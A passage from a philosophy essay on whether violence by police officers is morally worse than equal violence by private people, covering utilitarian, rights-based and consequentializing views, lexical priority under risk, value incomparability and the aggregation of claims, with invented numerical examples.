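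Both ideas apply to policing. An officer who hit people whenever he thought it would do some good would often be deciding in a hurry, while frightened or angry. A utilitarian police chief would therefore train recruits to regard hitting an innocent person as a betrayal, and to feel worse about it than a civilian would. Residents who know that officers think this way can rely on them and don't need to arm themselves. They would not trust officers who followed the rule only when someone was watching, so recruits must learn it without an exception for secret violence. The officer in the dark alley lacks the character his training was supposed to give him, and a utilitarian can blame him severely even though nobody found out.

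Utilitarians can deal with many of Pogge's examples in the same way. A government couldn't hide a lower standard of evidence for long. Innocent people might fear giving statements, and detectives would have less reason to keep looking once they had a plausible suspect. Crediting Michael Levin, Pogge himself mentions that drunk drivers facing execution might kill the officers who stopped them, since they would have little left to lose.

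A utilitarian who takes rules seriously can justify special training, heavier sentences for officers, strict rules of evidence and the strong feelings that most people have about police brutality. They can also explain why these should depend fairly little on the facts of a particular case. In the ordinary running of a police force, they may behave much like someone who believes that official violence is intrinsically worse.

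The rule that produces the most welfare may be a repugnant one. Hare thought we needn't worry about cases in which satisfying a Nazi's hatred outweighs the suffering it causes, because no actual Nazi's desires were that intense. Chang answers that the desires needn't be intense if there are enough Nazis. Suppose a police beating deprives a member of a despised minority of 100 units of welfare, and each resident who approves gains 0.01. If more than 10,000 residents approve, the beating increases total welfare. An appeal to public trust may not help, because the majority may trust the police more for doing it. Utilitarians can reply that such hatred does wider damage and that a better government would try to reduce it. That is very likely true, but the minority's protection then depends on the totals.

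The reply also changes what is wrong with the officer's assault. On the rule-based account, it is worse than the stranger's because a society does better if officers have firm habits against it. The passer-by might reasonably feel that this leaves her out. Her complaint is that the officer was supposed to protect her and broke her arm, and she would have that complaint even if the rule made no difference to anyone else.

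The distinction between levels causes a further difficulty for governments, because Hare's simple principles are for people who lack the time or information to think things through. A council deciding on night patrols has staff, months to deliberate and estimates of how many arms strangers and officers will break, so it is about as close to the critical level as anyone gets. At that level the utilitarian counts injuries, fear, lost trust and the effect of the decision on officers' habits. Once she has counted these, she has no further reason to give the officer's assault more weight than the stranger's.

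## Can official wrongs be counted as bad outcomes?

A consequentialist who thinks the officer's assault worse than the stranger's doesn't have to give up consequentialism. He can give up welfarism instead, and count each official wrong as a cost over and above anyone's loss of welfare:

V = W − k × (number of official wrongs)

The value of an outcome, V, is total welfare, W, minus k units for each official wrong. Setting k = 5 gives the earlier sum, which ranked S above O by subtracting 5 units per official assault.

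The formula is compatible with consequentialism because an act's outcome can include the act itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count as part of an outcome everything that would be true if the person acted. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that some good things are not good for anybody in particular, and an official wrong could likewise be bad without being bad for anybody in particular.

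If a broken arm is a loss of 10 units to its victim and k is 5, the stranger's assault counts as a loss of 10 and the officer's as a loss of 15, so w is 1.5. The officer's assault is still worse in the dark alley, since k doesn't depend on anyone finding out. The formula also gives a sensible result for the night patrols. They replace a loss of 30 with a loss of 10 + k, so they are worthwhile if k is below 20, or equivalently if w is below 3. Everyone has some extra reason to prevent official violence, so a bystander who can stop only one of two equally harmful assaults should stop the officer's.

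A fixed k has the same flaw as a fixed public insult, and we can correct it the same way, by letting k grow with the injury, though the main difficulty is harder to correct.

### One assault to prevent two

Suppose two officers in a police station are about to break the arms of two innocent prisoners. A third officer can stop them only by breaking the arm of an innocent passer-by, which would draw them outside. If he refuses, there are two official wrongs and a loss of 30 units, compared with one official wrong and a loss of 15 if he attacks her. The formula implies that he should attack her.

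Raising k makes this worse, because the gap between the two options is 10 + k. The more importance we give to official violence, the stronger his case for committing some. Even more oddly, on this view a plumber, as a private person, should break a stranger's arm if that is the only way to stop an officer from breaking someone else's, because this replaces a loss of 15 with a loss of 10.

Robert Nozick identified this problem in a general form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a theory that replaces the utilitarian goal of maximizing happiness with that of minimizing the weighted total of rights violations, and calls it a "utilitarianism of rights". Someone who held it might punish a man he knew to be innocent to stop an enraged mob from killing and burning its way through part of the town. The theory gives weight to rights, but Nozick thinks it includes them in the wrong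 place.

Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. On this view, the third officer must not break the passer-by's arm, whatever his colleagues are about to do. Nozick allows that someone could accept the constraint and also regard violations as bad outcomes. So the officer could still use V to choose among the options that wrong nobody, such as calling a superior or standing in front of the cells.

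Nozick acknowledges that it may seem irrational to refuse to commit one rights violation that would prevent two, if such violations matter so much. His answer starts from Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But the passer-by suffers the broken arm while the prisoners benefit, and there is no larger being, society, that experiences both. Nozick argues that using her like this fails to respect the fact that hers is the only life she has.

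The prisoners also have only one life each, and nobody will compensate them if the officer refuses. So the separateness of persons can't settle the matter alone, and Nozick also needs the idea of using someone. The officer would be using the passer-by as bait, but he doesn't use the prisoners at all if he stays where he is. People will accept the constraint if they think this difference matters a great deal, and will probably find it arbitrary if they don't.

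A constraint forbids the stranger's assault as firmly as the officer's, so by itself it gives no reason to think the officer's assault is worse. Nozick also leaves open whether someone may break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

### Valuing outcomes from the agent's position

In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Amartya Sen explored whether consequentialism could block the officer's trade by letting the value of an outcome depend on the position of the person evaluating it. According to the law professor Donald Regan, Sen discussed such a theory with apparent favour but did not recommend it. Regan's *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) gives the example of two fathers who must each give special weight to their own child's welfare. Both are maximizing value, but they rank the same outcomes differently.

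Later consequentialists apply the idea to a person's own wrongs. Suppose Abe can stop two other people from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his. He has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which they keep theirs. An observer has no reason to share that ranking.

For the officer, this means adding a personal penalty, m, for each wrong the evaluator himself commits:

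V for person i = W − k × (number of official wrongs) − m × (number of wrongs that i commits)

With k = 5 and m = 40, the third officer's options look like this from his own position:

| | Welfare lost | Official wrongs | Personal penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He refuses | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| He attacks the passer-by | 10 | 5 | 40 | 55 |

He should now refuse. But the ban has a limit. If his colleagues were about to commit four assaults, their total disvalue would be 60, and he should attack the passer-by to prevent them. If m were infinite, he should refuse however many assaults his colleagues were about to commit. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes an absolute ban on lying in roughly this way, with each person assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies.

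The personal penalty also has to depend on time. Suppose the officer himself arranged for the two prisoners to be hurt and now regrets it, but can prevent the harm only by breaking the passer-by's arm. If all his wrongs count equally, he should break it, since one wrong by him is better than two. Someone who thinks he still mustn't has to give special weight to the wrong he would be committing now.

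Regan points out that the theory has an awkward consequence for advice. A shopkeeper watching from across the road commits no wrong whatever the officer does, so she counts a loss of 15 if he attacks and 30 if he refuses. If he asks her what to do, the theory implies that she should tell him to attack, even though she knows it would be wrong for him to do so. A separate duty to give honest advice would solve this, but Regan notes that the theory would then no longer depend only on consequences.

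Regan also doubts that the value of an outcome can vary with the position of the person judging it. Sen's analogy was Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Both judgments can be objective. Regan replies that different light reaches the two viewers, which explains why their judgments differ. When a boy breaks his leg, his father and a neighbour are judging the same broken leg, and there is no similar difference in what reaches them. Regan can make sense of the claim that the father should care more about the leg, but thinks this is different from saying that the injury is worse from the father's position.

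A consequentialist may need only the claim about caring. If the officer should care more about not breaking the passer-by's arm than about preventing his colleagues' assaults, we can rank his options by what he ought to prefer, without calling any outcome "good from his position". The philosopher Douglas Portmore defends a view of this kind.

### Turning a duty into a ranking

Philosophers call this sort of restatement consequentializing. In 1993, James Dreier described the basic method, which builds whatever features of an act a moral theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence has lexical priority. A more mechanical method ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of all the forbidden alternatives. Dreier and Portmore have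 both argued that consequentializing works for every plausible moral theory.

But utilitarianism can be restated in Kantian terms in the same way. A Kantian could say that the right act is always the one that shows proper respect for humanity, and then add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure. She would agree with the utilitarian about every case while using Kant's language. So the fact that Gardner's view can be restated as a ranking is not much evidence that consequentialists were right about the officer.

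Campbell Brown argues that some theories resist the restatement. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, represents a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permissible options in any choice a person might face. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of outcomes whose top places always go to the permissible options. Brown proves that this is equivalent to meeting three conditions:

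- **Agent neutrality:** the same options are permissible for anyone who faces the same set of outcomes.
- **No dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every other choice that includes x.

A theory based on a single ranking meets all three. To prove the converse, Brown ranks y at least as high as x whenever y is permissible in a choice between just those two. Because there are no dilemmas, this ranks every pair.

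The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then z is wrong when x is the only alternative, so by dominance z is wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible in that three-way choice, z would also be wrong when y is the only alternative, which contradicts the assumption that z ranks at least as high as y. So y is wrong too, and the same argument shows that x is wrong. Then none of the three is permissible, which the ban on dilemmas rules out. Dominance extends the result from pairs to larger choices, and agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

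The ban on trading wrongs violates agent neutrality. Suppose either Officer Baker or Officer Cole will break someone's arm. If each must avoid committing the assault himself, Baker must choose the outcome in which Cole commits it, and Cole must choose the one in which Baker does. No single ranking of the two outcomes can support both choices, because it would have to place each outcome above the other.

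One possible escape is to use Sen's positions and rank pairs, each made up of an outcome and a person. Brown answers that too many rankings would then fit. Nobody has to choose between an outcome seen from Baker's position and one seen from Cole's, so we can change how Baker's pairs rank against Cole's without changing what either man should do. Brown concludes that such theories give each person something different to maximize, and that no single thing is "the good". He doesn't call them incoherent, so a defender of Sen's idea can accept the proof and deny that there had to be exactly one ranking. The dispute is then mostly about whether to call such theories "consequentialist".

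The proof does show, though, that if nothing fixes how Baker's assault from Baker's position compares with a stranger's assault from the stranger's position, we can't use the personal penalty to judge which of them did the graver wrong. We can judge that only by k, which everyone counts.

Violations of dominance are less familiar. In Brown's example, an option is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as every alternative. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the option worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is wrong. If they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the option worth 80 becomes permissible, even though the option worth 100 is still available.

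Common rules about force produce the same pattern. Suppose an off-duty officer sees a fight so dangerous that she has no duty to step in. If she can only stand by or break the attacker's arm, both are permissible. If she could also stop him by locking a door, at no greater risk, breaking his arm becomes wrong because it is unnecessary, but standing by remains permissible. A rule that force must be necessary doesn't fit a fixed ranking of outcomes, even for one person, because the extra option changes whether she may break his arm but not whether she may stand by.

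Dilemmas are probably the least troubling case. If an officer can reach only one of two victims, a theory on which he does wrong whenever he fails to protect someone implies that every option is wrong. Dreier replies that theories with this result are implausible anyway. On Gardner's reading, *Sophie's Choice* isn't a dilemma in Brown's sense, because Sophie was justified. But a ranking that records only which acts were permissible leaves out the duty she breached, which Gardner considers the important part of the case.

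### Whether the ranking explains the wrong

W. D. Ross, a critic of utilitarianism, argued in 1939 that if broken promises are bad, it is because breaking a promise is wrong. The same objection applies to k. We subtract 5 units because we already think the officer did something worse than the stranger, so the 5 units can't explain why the officer's act was worse.

The penalty formula may also be circular. A consequentialist decides whether attacking the passer-by is wrong by calculating V, but to calculate V he must know whether the attack counts as an official wrong. He can avoid this by defining what he counts without the word "wrong", for example as an official's attack on someone who has done nothing to forfeit protection. He then has to explain why those attacks matter more than others, and the natural answer is Gardner's duty to protect.

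Portmore thinks the critics reverse the order of explanation. He holds that people act to affect how the world goes, so their reasons for acting come from their reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. On this view, the officer ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't attack the passer-by, and that is why he mustn't attack.

Christopher Howard objected in 2021 that this gives the wrong reason not to kill. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that you should refuse because of the sixth person's value, not because you ought to prefer that you don't kill anyone yourself. Portmore answers that the victim's value can explain what you ought to prefer. On his account, you ought to prefer not to use her as a mere means because she is owed respect, and killing her is wrong because you ought to have that preference.

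This is consistent, but the middle step seems to add little. If respect for the passer-by explains what the officer should prefer, it could presumably also explain what he should do without that step. Only people who share Portmore's general view of action have much reason to include it.

A different reply is that a ranking doesn't need to explain anything. Scanlon (2001), in *Sen and Consequentialism*, distinguishes foundational consequentialism, which starts from a notion of value and uses it to explain rights and duties, from representational consequentialism. A penalty that we add because we already believe in the officer's duty can only be representational, since it assumes the duty rather than explaining it. Dreier would not object to this, because he thinks that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are one view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and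 in Fahrenheit.

Others use the notation because it is convenient. Seth Lazar, who is not a consequentialist, restates his theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to cases where people lack information. Suppose an officer thinks a man is about to break two people's arms, and can stop him only by breaking his arm. If the officer is right, the blow is justified and makes the outcome 10 units better. If he is mistaken, and we count the mistake as a wrong, the blow makes the outcome 10 + 5 + 40 = 55 units worse. If p is the chance that the man is innocent, striking is worthwhile when 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 55 × p, so p must be below about 15 per cent. For a civilian, without the 5 units for an official wrong, the limit is about 17 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the earlier claim that an officer must take more care than a civilian not to hurt an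 innocent person. Such limits would be difficult to work out from the bare statement that officers have a special duty.

### The person who has the complaint

A theory might try to represent three features of the officer's special duty. The duty made his wrong more serious, it seemed to forbid him to commit one wrong to prevent two, and he owed it to the passer-by.

| Version | Officer's wrong is graver | No trading of wrongs | Owed to the victim |
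|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for every official wrong (k) | Yes | No | No |
| Personal penalty (m) | No | Yes, up to a limit if m is finite | No |
| Both penalties | Yes | Yes, up to a limit if m is finite | No |
| Constraint alone | No | Yes | Only if it rests on her rights |
| Constraint together with k | Yes | Yes | Only if it rests on her rights |

The last column is the hardest to fill. Vallentyne explains in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* that breaching a duty owed to a person wrongs that person. He contrasts such duties with an imaginary duty not to eat bananas that would hold even if everyone consented to eating one and it was in everyone's interest. Breaching that duty would wrong nobody. Yet a formula that subtracts 5 units for every banana eaten would look just like the one for official wrongs.

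We could include in each outcome a list of the people whom officials wrong, and not count an act as a wrong if the person consented to it. The ranking of outcomes would then depend partly on people's choices. But it would still measure only how bad each outcome is, and would leave out the fact that the person wronged is the one who can demand an apology or forgive the official.

Nozick's constraint comes closer because his reason for it concerns the person the officer would use. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, similarly supports Thomas Nagel's suggestion that constraints are closely connected with the relation between an agent and his victim. The personal penalty blocks the same trade, but it refers only to the officer and not to the passer-by. A court needs to know to whom the officer owed his duty to decide whom he must compensate, though a council comparing patrol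 schemes may not.

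## Can official and private violence be weighed on one scale?

A city council can fund only one of two programmes. Closer supervision of the police would prevent one assault by an officer, and better street lighting would prevent n assaults by strangers. Each assault would break an innocent person's arm and affect nobody else. Either programme would prevent violence, so a constraint on committing violence doesn't settle the choice. The council has to decide how many assaults by strangers are as bad as one by an officer.

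The council could multiply official assaults by a fixed weight, such as w = 2. It could give lexical priority to preventing official violence, so that no number of private assaults outweighs one official assault. It could apply that priority only until at least 100 private assaults are at stake, then use a multiplier of 2. Or it could accept that any w from 1 to 4 is reasonable, and prefer a programme only if it does at least as well as the other at every weight in that range and better at some.

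| Model | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier (w = 2) | Supervision | Lighting | Lighting | Lighting |
| Lexical priority | Supervision | Supervision | Supervision | Supervision |
| Threshold (100 private assaults) | Supervision | Supervision | Supervision | Lighting |
| Range (w from 1 to 4) | Supervision | Either | Lighting | Lighting |

A fixed multiplier w always gives an answer, but the council has no good source for its value, because neither the renters' ratio of four nor the American sentencing ratio of about 1.9 is an estimate of it.

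A threshold of 100 and a multiplier of 100 give the same results in the table, but they differ when more than one official assault is at stake. Suppose supervision would prevent 30 official assaults and lighting would prevent 150 private ones. With a multiplier of 100, the official assaults count as 3,000 private ones, so the council should choose supervision. With the threshold, official violence has lost its priority and the official assaults count as only 60 private ones, so the council should choose lighting.

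The threshold also makes the answer depend on how the council groups its decisions. Suppose that in each of two districts, lighting would prevent 60 private assaults and supervision would prevent one official assault. If the council decides for each district separately, it should choose supervision. If it makes one decision for both, lighting would prevent 120 private assaults, and it should choose lighting. A threshold may suit emergencies, where it is clear which harms to count together, but it is a poor rule for budgets.

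### Lexical priority and small risks

Some people might accept lexical priority even if it meant letting strangers break 1,000 arms to stop an officer from breaking one. It is harder to accept when the official assault is only possible, as it nearly always is when a council makes a decision.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways a believer in lexical priority could treat risk. The first is to hold that any chance of the worse wrong, however small, outweighs any amount of the lesser harm. The council would then have to reject patrols that were certain to prevent 1,000 muggings if they added a one-in-a-million chance of an assault by an officer. Every officer who leaves the station adds some chance of an assault, so the council could hardly have a police force.

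The second is that lexical priority applies only when the worse wrong is certain. But nobody can be certain in advance that an officer will attack someone, so the priority would never affect a decision.

The third option is to choose a cut-off, such as 1 per cent, and give lexical priority only to risks above it. Suppose each night's patrol does a great deal of good but carries a 0.5 per cent chance of an official assault. Each patrol is then permissible, whether or not the others go ahead. But over a year of 365 patrols, the chance of at least one official assault is about 84 per cent, so the cut-off rules out the year's programme while allowing each patrol in it. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, it is right to do both.

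If only the risk to each individual mattered, the council could accept a year of patrols because no particular resident faces much danger. Huemer challenges this kind of test with the case of a soldier who has two ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10 per cent risk to any one innocent person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy the city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk.

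Treating an official assault as infinitely bad doesn't help either. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. If a death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so the calculation ranks the drugs equally. By the same reasoning, the council would have no reason to prefer careful officers to reckless ones.

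Smith credits a better approach to Chad Lee-Stronach, who argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. The approach scores different kinds of value separately, so one can prefer the safest drug, and it ignores risks below some very low level. Smith would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable it is. A council might then ignore the risk of assault by officers in a well-run force but not in one where beatings are routine. The distinction is attractive, but even a well-run force will probably have a violent officer eventually, and it seems wrong to plan as if it won't.

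Huemer proposes giving the worse wrong a large but finite weight and multiplying that weight by the wrong's probability. If the weight w is 2, a 0.5 per cent chance of an official assault counts as 0.01 private assaults. The council can then reject patrols that carry serious risks without having to reject all patrols. This seems the better way to take official violence seriously, unless someone can show why no finite weight would be large enough.

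### Would one slap make the difference?

A councillor compares two outcomes. In A, an officer breaks one person's arm. In B, strangers break three people's arms and slap a fourth person. After long thought, she can't call either outcome worse. They might be equally bad. To test this, let B+ be B without the slap.

1. Neither A nor B is worse than the other.
2. B+ is less bad than B.
3. B+ is not less bad than A.
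4. So A and B are not equally bad.

If A and B were equally bad, anything less bad than B would also be less bad than A. But removing the slap doesn't help the councillor decide. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz made it famous with the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career doesn't make it seem better than the musical one.

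Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. He thought a person has reasons for choosing each and can rationally choose either. On this view, the councillor hasn't overlooked anything, because there is no fact about which outcome is worse.

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but denies that the options are incomparable. Her *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument, applied to violence, starts with a stranger's slap, which is clearly less bad than A. We then make the private harm worse in small steps, through bruises and fractures, until we reach B. Chang thinks such a small change can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, A and B must be comparable, even though neither is worse and they aren't equally bad.

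Chang's reasoning resembles a well-known fallacy. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, but it doesn't follow that a million grains are not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that her reasoning may have the same flaw, and that this would explain why it seems so plausible.

John Broome argues that "worse" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, there may be no determinate answer as to whether A is worse than B, less bad or equally bad. Broome also argued that this vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument depends on the principle, roughly, that if B is definitely not worse than A, and it isn't definitely false that A is worse than B, then A is worse than B.

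Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample to Broome's principle. Sculptors are soldering a crown onto a bronze statue, and it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is certainly no lighter than the original bronze, and it isn't definitely false that it is heavier. Broome's principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier, but because the crown's status is vague, so is whether the statue is heavier. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness excludes incommensurability. But the vagueness diagnosis doesn't need Broome's principle, and Elson defends the diagnosis without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

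Some philosophers think it is a mistake even to make certain comparisons. Raz gives the example of being offered a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. In his view, someone who would put companionship and money on one scale isn't capable of real companionship. Similarly, a police chief who worked out how many muggings were as bad as one beating by an officer might seem unfit for the job.

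Elizabeth Anderson argues that a comparison which serves no practical purpose may have no true answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Chang replies that we sometimes have to make the comparisons Anderson rejects. The council's choice seems to be such a case, because it has to fund one programme or the other, whereas an officer on patrol can refuse to think about exchange rates between official and private violence.

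### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues reject incomparability altogether. They argue that if we can judge two things for badness at all, one of them is worse or they are equally bad. Their view also rules out parity, which is supposed to hold when neither thing is worse and the two are not equally bad.

Their first argument comes from ordinary inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. That inference would fail if the papers were incomparable, because Taylor's wouldn't be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's wouldn't be better. Likewise, "the officer's assault isn't as bad as the three muggings" seems to imply that the muggings are worse.

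Their second argument relies on the principle that anything very bad is worse than anything that isn't. Suppose A is incomparable with both B and B+, and that B is very bad but B+, which lacks the slap, isn't. If A is very bad, it is worse than B+. If A isn't very bad, B is worse than A. Either way, A is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

This particular slap may not make that difference. But if we start with one slap and add small harms until there are a thousand broken arms, one of the additions must turn an outcome that isn't very bad into one that is. Nothing could be incomparable with both the outcome before that addition and the outcome after it. It would be strange if incomparability disappeared exactly there and existed on either side. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to arguments of this kind and defend the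 possibility of incomparability.

If every pair is comparable, we need another explanation of why the small-improvement argument seems convincing. Dorr and colleagues point out that people say a borderline bald man isn't bald but isn't not bald either. People who say this presumably mean that neither description is definitely true. The councillor may likewise mean only that neither outcome is definitely worse.

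People also use "equally good" loosely. If the head of a hiring committee says two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would have put one of them ahead. The councillor may be judging just as roughly when she first compares A with B. Removing the slap draws attention to a difference she ignored at first.

Neither explanation gives the council a value for w. If Dorr and colleagues are right, some number of slaps would make B worse than A, but perhaps nobody can say what it is. They compare this with the idea that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. If so, the council almost always has a right answer, even when no amount of study would reveal it.

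### Using a range of weights

People who disagree about why some harms are hard to compare can still use a range of weights. Broome can treat the range as the different ways of making "worse" precise, while Raz or Ruth Chang can treat it as the weights that a reasonable person could adopt. The range also fits an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and the two are on a par if reason permits either preference.

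In the next table, the council has four plans, none of which would prevent every assault. A plan's loss is the number of private assaults it would fail to prevent plus w times the number of official ones.

| Plan | Official assaults | Private assaults | Loss at w = 1 | Loss at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 19 |

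Plan 2 is better than plan 3 because it leaves fewer assaults of both kinds. The council has to compare the plans at the same weight, and plan 2 has the smaller loss at any given weight, even though the two ranges of loss overlap (9 to 15 for plan 2 and 11 to 20 for plan 3). Plan 1 is better than plan 4 for the same reason. Plan 2 is also better than plan 4, even though it leaves one more official assault, because plan 4 would be better only if w exceeded 8.

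The council can therefore discard plans 3 and 4 without agreeing on a value for w. The choice between plans 1 and 2 remains open, because plan 1 is better if w is above 2.5 and worse if w is below it. The slap test gives the expected result. If plan 1 left 11 private assaults instead of 12, it would be better than before, but the choice would still depend on whether w was above 2.

To choose between the last two plans, the council has to accept a weaker standard than being at least as good as every alternative. Amartya Sen's version of maximization requires only that no available option be better than the one chosen. Ruth Chang thinks this isn't enough when options are incomparable, but she allows a justified choice between options that are on a par. So if plans 1 and 2 are on a par, the council may choose either one under both views. It can also consider factors the calculation left out,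 such as which plan would be easier to reverse, or simply vote.

A range of weights can also settle some choices under risk. Suppose there is an even chance that a new stadium will open in the city. Under scheme X, officials will break one person's arm if it opens, and private people will break three people's arms if it doesn't. Scheme Y reverses these outcomes and adds a slap from a stranger in either case. Whether or not the stadium opens, it is unclear which scheme turns out better. But if an arm broken by an official is as bad as w arms broken by private people, and a slap is a tenth as bad as one privately broken arm, the expected loss is (w + 3)/2 for X and (w + 3)/2 + 0.1 for Y, so X is better on every weight.

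The philosopher Caspar Hare reached the same verdict about choices with this structure, though others still dispute it. The council can reasonably follow him, since both schemes carry the same chance that an official will break one person's arm and the same chance that private people will break three arms, and only Y adds a slap.

The range has to be fairly narrow to be useful. Extending it to 100 would leave plans 2 and 4 unranked as well. Even the range from 1 to 4 is too wide to settle whether Chicago should hire another tactical officer, since the answer changed at about 1.82.

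### Permissible steps to a worse result

Allowing either option creates a difficulty when choices come one after another. Suppose a city's current policy leaves one official assault a year. The council replaces it with a policy that leaves three private assaults, which is an improvement if w is above 3. The next year it adopts a policy that leaves one official assault and one private assault, which is an improvement if w is below 2. Each switch was permissible, but the city now has one more assault a year than it started with. If it then pays to restore the original policy, it will have spent money to get back to where it began.

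No single weight supports both switches. The council can avoid the bad result by treating its first choice as a commitment. It acted as if w was at least 3 when it gave up the original policy, so it should use only weights from 3 to 4 the following year. The second switch would then clearly be a mistake, because the new policy's loss would be between 4 and 5, compared with 3 for the policy it replaced.

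Ruth Chang's theory of choice supports something like this. She thinks when the reasons we already have don't settle a choice between options on a par, we can create a new reason by committing ourselves to one of them. A council can stick to its policy even if, as one might object, a past choice between two permissible policies can't make either of them better. It only needs to see that changing weights every year can leave residents worse off by any standard.

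Broome thinks people can end up worse off without being irrational, as long as they have changed their minds and repudiate the earlier choice. If an election brings in councillors who think w is below 2, they may sincerely reject their predecessors' decision. The residents may still end up with an extra broken arm, though nobody has been inconsistent. This is a drawback of letting different people choose the weight over time, and even precise weights wouldn't prevent it if they kept changing.

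### Should the council add up the victims at all?

Under every model in the first table except lexical priority, many private assaults can outweigh one official assault. Some philosophers object to adding up different people's losses in this way. John Taurek argued in 1977 that if we can save either one person or five others from death, we have no reason to save the five just because there are more of them. He pointed out that nobody suffers five deaths, and he would have tossed a coin to give each person an equal chance.

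In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, the losses to the larger group are much smaller. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss would be nearly as great as his.

If the council compared victims only one at a time and always helped the person with the strongest claim, multiplying the strength of claims against official violence by just 1.01 would give them lexical priority. Suppose a person whose arm an officer would break has a claim of strength 10.1, and each person whose arm a stranger would break has a claim of strength 10. The council would help the officer's victim even if there were a million people in the other group, because none of them has as strong a claim.

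In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve argues that we should add up only relevant claims, meaning those close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. This is meant to explain why many people think we should save a large number from being permanently bedridden before we save one person from death, but should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve proposes that, in public health decisions, a person's claim counts if we could sympathize with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

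This test doesn't support lexical priority for official violence when the injuries are equal. If a stranger is about to break a woman's arm, we can easily sympathize with her wish to be protected first, even if a police officer is about to break someone else's. Her claim therefore counts, and so do the claims of 999 other people in her position.

If claims depend only on what each victim stands to lose, official status makes no difference. Three arms broken by private people outweigh one broken by an official, just as they would if w were 1. If no number of slaps can outweigh the officer's assault, the same is true of an equally harmful assault by a stranger.

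The council could change the rule by measuring claims partly by the gravity of the wrong. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A stranger's victim has a claim of 10 to be spared a broken arm, an officer's victim has a claim of 15 to be spared the same injury, and each person whose wrist a stranger would sprain has a claim of 2.5. The sprains are relevant to the stranger's assault, since a fifth of 10 is 2, and five sprains outweigh that assault. They aren't relevant to the officer's assault, since a fifth of 15 is 3, so even a thousand sprains can't outweigh it.

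Unlike a simple multiplier, this approach gives official violence limited priority over minor injuries and none over equal ones. But a small change in the numbers can decide whether a thousand people count at all. If the officer's victim had a claim of 12 instead of 15, the sprains would be relevant again. The council would still have to decide how much the officer's role strengthens a victim's claim, which is the same problem as choosing w.

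## Should governments give official violence extra weight when they set policy?

A city council needs a weight for official violence only when a policy would reduce official violence and increase private violence, or the reverse. Christopher Lewis, a legal philosopher, and Adaner Usmani, a sociologist, think that hiring more police in the United States would not create this conflict, though it seems to. In *The Injustice of Under-Policing in America* (2022), they point out that the country locks up about three people for every police officer it employs, whereas the rest of the developed world employs about three and a half officers for every prisoner. They propose drastically shortening American prison sentences and spending the savings on police until the ratio is similar to that of other developed countries. That would mean about two million fewer prisoners and half a million more officers,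 with no increase in total spending.

### Counting the lives

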